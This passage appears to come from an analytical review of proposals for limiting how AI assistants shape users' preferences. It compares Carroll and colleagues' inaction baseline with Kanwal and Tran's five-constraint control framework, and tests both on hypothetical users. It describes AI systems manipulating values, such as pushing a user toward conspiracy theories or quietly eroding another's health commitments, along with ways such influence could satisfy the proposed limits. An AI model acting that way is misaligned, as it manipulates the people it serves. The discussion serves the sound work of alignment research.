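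The problem grows once AI is part of ordinary life. Suppose a powerful AI has to work out what people would value if AI were not influencing them. It could imagine a world that had banned AI, but people who would do that are probably more cautious than we are, and so differ from us in more than their lack of AI. Or it could imagine a world whose AI systems all tried to leave people's values alone. But it isn't clear what that would involve, because an AI can change attitudes just by existing. Chess programs have changed how people think about chess without trying to persuade anybody. Nobody can survey the people in either imagined world, so whoever made the estimate would have a good deal of freedom over the result, and the AI itself might be the one making it.

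A narrower reading, which is easier to measure, counts only what changes when one assistant is switched off and the rest of the world stays as it is. Suppose five companies offer dinner assistants and all five show burgers every night, so that the user orders burgers 70% of the time whichever they use. Switching off one assistant doesn't change the user's orders, because the user moves to another. By this reading none of the five influences anybody, though together they have raised burgers from 25% of orders to 70%. Performative power has the same problem, since it falls to zero when firms offer perfect substitutes.

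Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice. They defend it as a tool for analysis, and argue that where nobody can define it, developers have more reason to be careful about influence. Defenders of the veto rule can add that it at least limits the harm, because whatever sort of person a user becomes, that person would not, by their own ratings, have preferred the assistant's absence. This limit is useful for a single product that people can do without, because a trial could compare its users with people who use ordinary websites and apps instead. It is much less useful against influence that every available assistant shares, and Charlie's case shows that influence can satisfy the rule and still leave a user worse off from day to day.

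### One set of numbers, two stories

Bob's case and Diana's have the same numbers, so if an AI ought to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, any rule that uses only the numbers will be wrong in one of the cases. This applies to every rule above. Those in the table all leave Bob alone, but they don't nudge Diana either.

One could object that the description of the two cases is incomplete and should include whatever makes them different. Carroll and colleagues agree in principle. They prove that an ordinary decision process can represent any judgement of how good each possible course of events would be, provided that its states record the whole history. But somebody has to make that judgement first, and they doubt that designers could collect everything morally relevant as ratings. They think it quite likely that real systems would learn nearly the same numbers for situations that people judge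 in opposite ways.

A formal test therefore needs information that the ratings don't include. In the philosophical accounts, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it came about, but Bob's and Diana's tables of ratings don't show whether the AI lied, whether the person could have stopped it, or whether they saw a reason for the change. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people rate the change from one self to another, as well as the steps that each self lives through. A tired Diana might dislike every nudge and still be glad to become someone who exercises, while Bob would presumably hate the idea of becoming a believer, so the ratings for the two cases would differ. But an AI that can change what people want can also change how they rate such changes.

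### Value formation as a control problem

In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran (2026) start from the need for richer inputs. They think influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and often good, and that a rule that keeps recommending inaction is of little use. They treat alignment as a problem in control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. Their system includes the person, and the aim is to keep the development of the person's values within limits.

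Their model tracks more than Carroll and colleagues' does. It separates what a person wants from what they believe about the world, and the AI's actions from the way an interface presents them, which designers control. It also divides preferences into layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments that form part of someone's identity, and abstract values. The AI maximises its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

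1. Inner coherence: the layers must not conflict too much over time.
2. Reflective endorsement: at the end, the person must not look back on what happened with too much regret.
3. Bounded influence: the person's preferences must not move too far from a baseline.
4. Epistemic integrity: factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences must not be expected to grow.
5. Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the AI is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

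Keeping beliefs separate is an advance because it can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. The fourth constraint forbids conspiracy theories for Bob because they would add to his factual errors, but it does not forbid nudging Diana to go for a run, which would not give her a false belief. The constraint covers only matters of fact, so it does not apply to the lake or the music school, neither of which involves a mistake.

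The formula for bounded influence is less careful than the idea behind it. It measures the gap $d$ between the preferences expected under the AI's policy $\pi$ and those expected under a baseline policy $\pi_0$, and limits the sum of the gaps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right) \le B$$

Kanwal and Tran's first limit compares averages, so it would show no influence from an AI that was equally likely to make a moderate user fervently left-wing or fervently right-wing. Carroll and colleagues' ban would catch this, because it compares the probabilities of every possible course. Kanwal and Tran's limit also adds up the person's differences from the baseline at every step, so somebody who develops a lifelong love of music uses up more of the allowance than somebody who tires of it in a month. Their second limit, $\delta_{\max}$, caps the gap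 at any one step. They describe it as a limit on speed, but it limits how far a person can ever be from the baseline, and the AI could take them that far in a single step. To limit speed, it would have to cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The faults in both limits look easy to repair.

Alice's assistant is a harder test. By soothing her, it ends the conflict between her cravings and her commitment to her health. The measures of inner coherence that Kanwal and Tran suggest depend only on how much the layers disagree, so giving up the commitment scores as well as honouring it. She has no regret, so the regret constraint is met, because it depends on the judgement of the person she has become, as final reward does. If she would have lapsed without help, the gap from a no-intervention baseline is small. If the assistant comforted her without saying anything false, it has not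 added to her factual errors. Only the estimate of her well-being could still protect her. Kanwal and Tran intend it to include objective goods as well as satisfaction, so a good estimate would count her health. But then somebody has to decide what is good for Alice, as they would when choosing a privileged set of values.

Kanwal and Tran call the five constraints one possible set, and leave the choice of distances, tolerances and baseline to later work. The baseline can vary with the setting, so designers might compare a teaching program with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. They concede that a no-intervention baseline is the wrong standard when a person's current course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, since protecting the person's agency may then require the AI to intervene. They want the requirements to grow with a system's influence, so a program that people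 use briefly could have a simpler model of its users than one they use for years.
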